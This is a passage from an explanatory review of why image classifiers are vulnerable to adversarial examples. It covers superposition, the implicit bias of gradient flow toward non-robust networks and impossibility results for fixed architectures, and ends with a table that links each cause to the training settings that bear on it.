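A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to one another. It can represent many more than n features if their directions overlap, which works well as long as few features are active at once. Researchers call this superposition.

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and stores 1,000 features in random directions. Two directions typically overlap by about 0.1, so a fully active feature raises or lowers the reading for another feature by about 0.1. If an ordinary image activates five features, their combined effect on a sixth is usually about 0.2. The network can learn a threshold that filters out signals this weak.

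An attacker can change each of the other 999 features by 0.0125, choosing the sign of each change so that it raises the target feature's reading. Together, these changes raise the reading by about 1, so the network responds as if the target feature were fully present. If the feature directions didn't overlap, the same changes would not affect the reading. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues for this mechanism and claims that the errors compound from layer to layer.

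*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes small models built to show this mechanism. Their vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, under attacks that could change an input by at most a tenth of the average input's length. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the tests to vision transformers, a type of image classifier built without convolutions. It finds that correlations between features, and how rarely each feature is active, determine which directions overlap and therefore which attacks succeed.

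The evidence from trained networks is less direct because nobody has a full list of their features. The review reports that an estimate of the number of features per dimension correlates at about 0.99 with vulnerability, and that this estimate falls under adversarial training. But adversarial training changes much else about a network, so the correlation doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Other work compares the pattern of an attack with the overlap between classes in the network's final layer. The match becomes closer as researchers narrow the layer before the final one, but this doesn't identify the features inside the network either.

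*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* concludes only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change, so superposition may be the main cause in networks that are short of capacity and matter little in others. Network width is the obvious setting to test. Burkard and Lagesse found only a slight benefit from more filters, but they didn't measure superposition, and their networks may already have had enough capacity for the few features needed to recognize digits.

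### Gradient methods can pass over robust networks

Even when a robust network exists and the data are sufficient, training may produce a different one. A large network can fit its training images in many ways, and the optimizer has an implicit bias, meaning that it tends to find some of these solutions rather than others.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that the bias can work against robustness. It studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems show that once such a network fits its data, gradient flow steers it towards a solution that satisfies the mathematical conditions for having the smallest sum of squared weights while classifying every training example with a fixed lead.

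A simplified example shows why small weights can be a bad sign. Suppose there are 100 training images, 50 in each class, with 3,072 values of about 1 in size, and all the images are at right angles to one another. Here are two networks that classify them with the same lead:

- **Two hidden units.** One unit adds up how well the input matches every image in class +1, and the other does the same for class −1. The larger total wins.
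- **A hundred hidden units.** Each unit responds to one training image, and only if the input matches it at least half as well as the image matches itself.

An attacker can fool the first network by adding a little of every image in the other class and subtracting a little of every image in the correct one. The 100 small effects add up, so a change of length 5.5 is enough. The units of the second network do not respond to such weak matches, so the attacker needs a change of at least 27.7, compared with a distance of 78 between the training images. But the squared weights add up to about 0.5 in the first network and 200 in the second, because the thresholds need large weights of their own. A bias towards small weights therefore favours the fragile network.

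*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) finds the same conflict for data that form well-separated clusters. The clusters are far enough apart for robust networks to exist, but the implicit bias of gradient flow leads it to a non-robust one. The same bias helps the network classify new inputs correctly.

Both results have a narrow scope. The 2022 theorems apply only up to a certain number of training examples, and that limit falls as the images become more alike. Photographs are much more alike than the images in the example above. The same work leaves open whether the results extend to deeper networks or to optimizers with a different bias.

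In these theorems, the optimizer is part of the cause, because the data allow a robust network but the optimizer reaches a non-robust one. But the theorems give no reason to think that a better learning rate would fix this. Gradient flow has no learning rate, and lowering the rate in real training only brings training closer to gradient flow. Raising the rate moves training further from gradient flow and may lead to a different, flatter solution, but the theorems don't show that this solution would be robust. Stronger weight decay could make the network in the example more vulnerable, since it also favours small weights.

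Ma's comparison of SGD with Adam and RMSProp suggests that changing the optimizer may help somewhat. But the ordinary loss does not favor robust networks. In the example, both networks fit the training images equally well, and in Tsipras and colleagues' data the fragile classifier has the lower loss. Adversarial training changes which network fits best, so it doesn't depend on the optimizer happening to be biased toward robust networks.

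Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić reached a broader negative result in 2021. According to Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, they showed that any method of training a network with a fixed architecture must allow for cases where the result is either inaccurate or unstable. If this holds, no choice of learning rate or optimizer can rule out failure in every case while the architecture stays fixed, even though stable networks exist, according to the title of their paper. The theorem doesn't show that failures are common on photographs. Higham also notes that results about inevitable weakness can guide better designs, because a developer can look for an assumption to break. Here the obvious candidate is the fixed architecture.

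### How the causes relate to model settings

The causes in the table can act together. For example, a network may learn fragile features, store them in overlapping directions and fit a few wrong labels.

| Cause | Main assumption | Evidence | Settings that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | Noisy data, with no built-in knowledge of the classes | Proof for Gaussian data; large gap between training and test accuracy under attack | Amount of data, architecture, dropout with TRADES |
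| Conflict with clean accuracy | The most predictive evidence is fragile, and classes overlap | Proof for artificial data; benchmark classes appear separate | Training budget, β in TRADES |
| Non-robust features | Photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the class | Networks learn from relabelled adversarial images | Training budget, choice of training images |
| Fitting wrong labels | Some labels are wrong and training fits them | Black-and-white image experiment | Training length, label cleaning |
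| Random initial weights | Training doesn't remove the initial fragility | Calculation for untrained networks; enlarged digits | Input resolution, adversarial training |
| Too few parameters | Concentrated data, noisy labels and a very close fit | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant | Width, depth, early stopping |
| Superposition | More features than neurons, few active at once | Toy models; correlations in trained networks | Width, adversarial training |
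| Implicit bias of gradient methods | Shallow ReLU networks, limited data, infinitely small steps | Proofs that training misses robust networks | Optimizer, adversarial training; effect of learning rate unknown |
| Fixed architecture | The method must work in every case | Proof that inaccurate or unstable cases exist | Letting the architecture depend on the problem |
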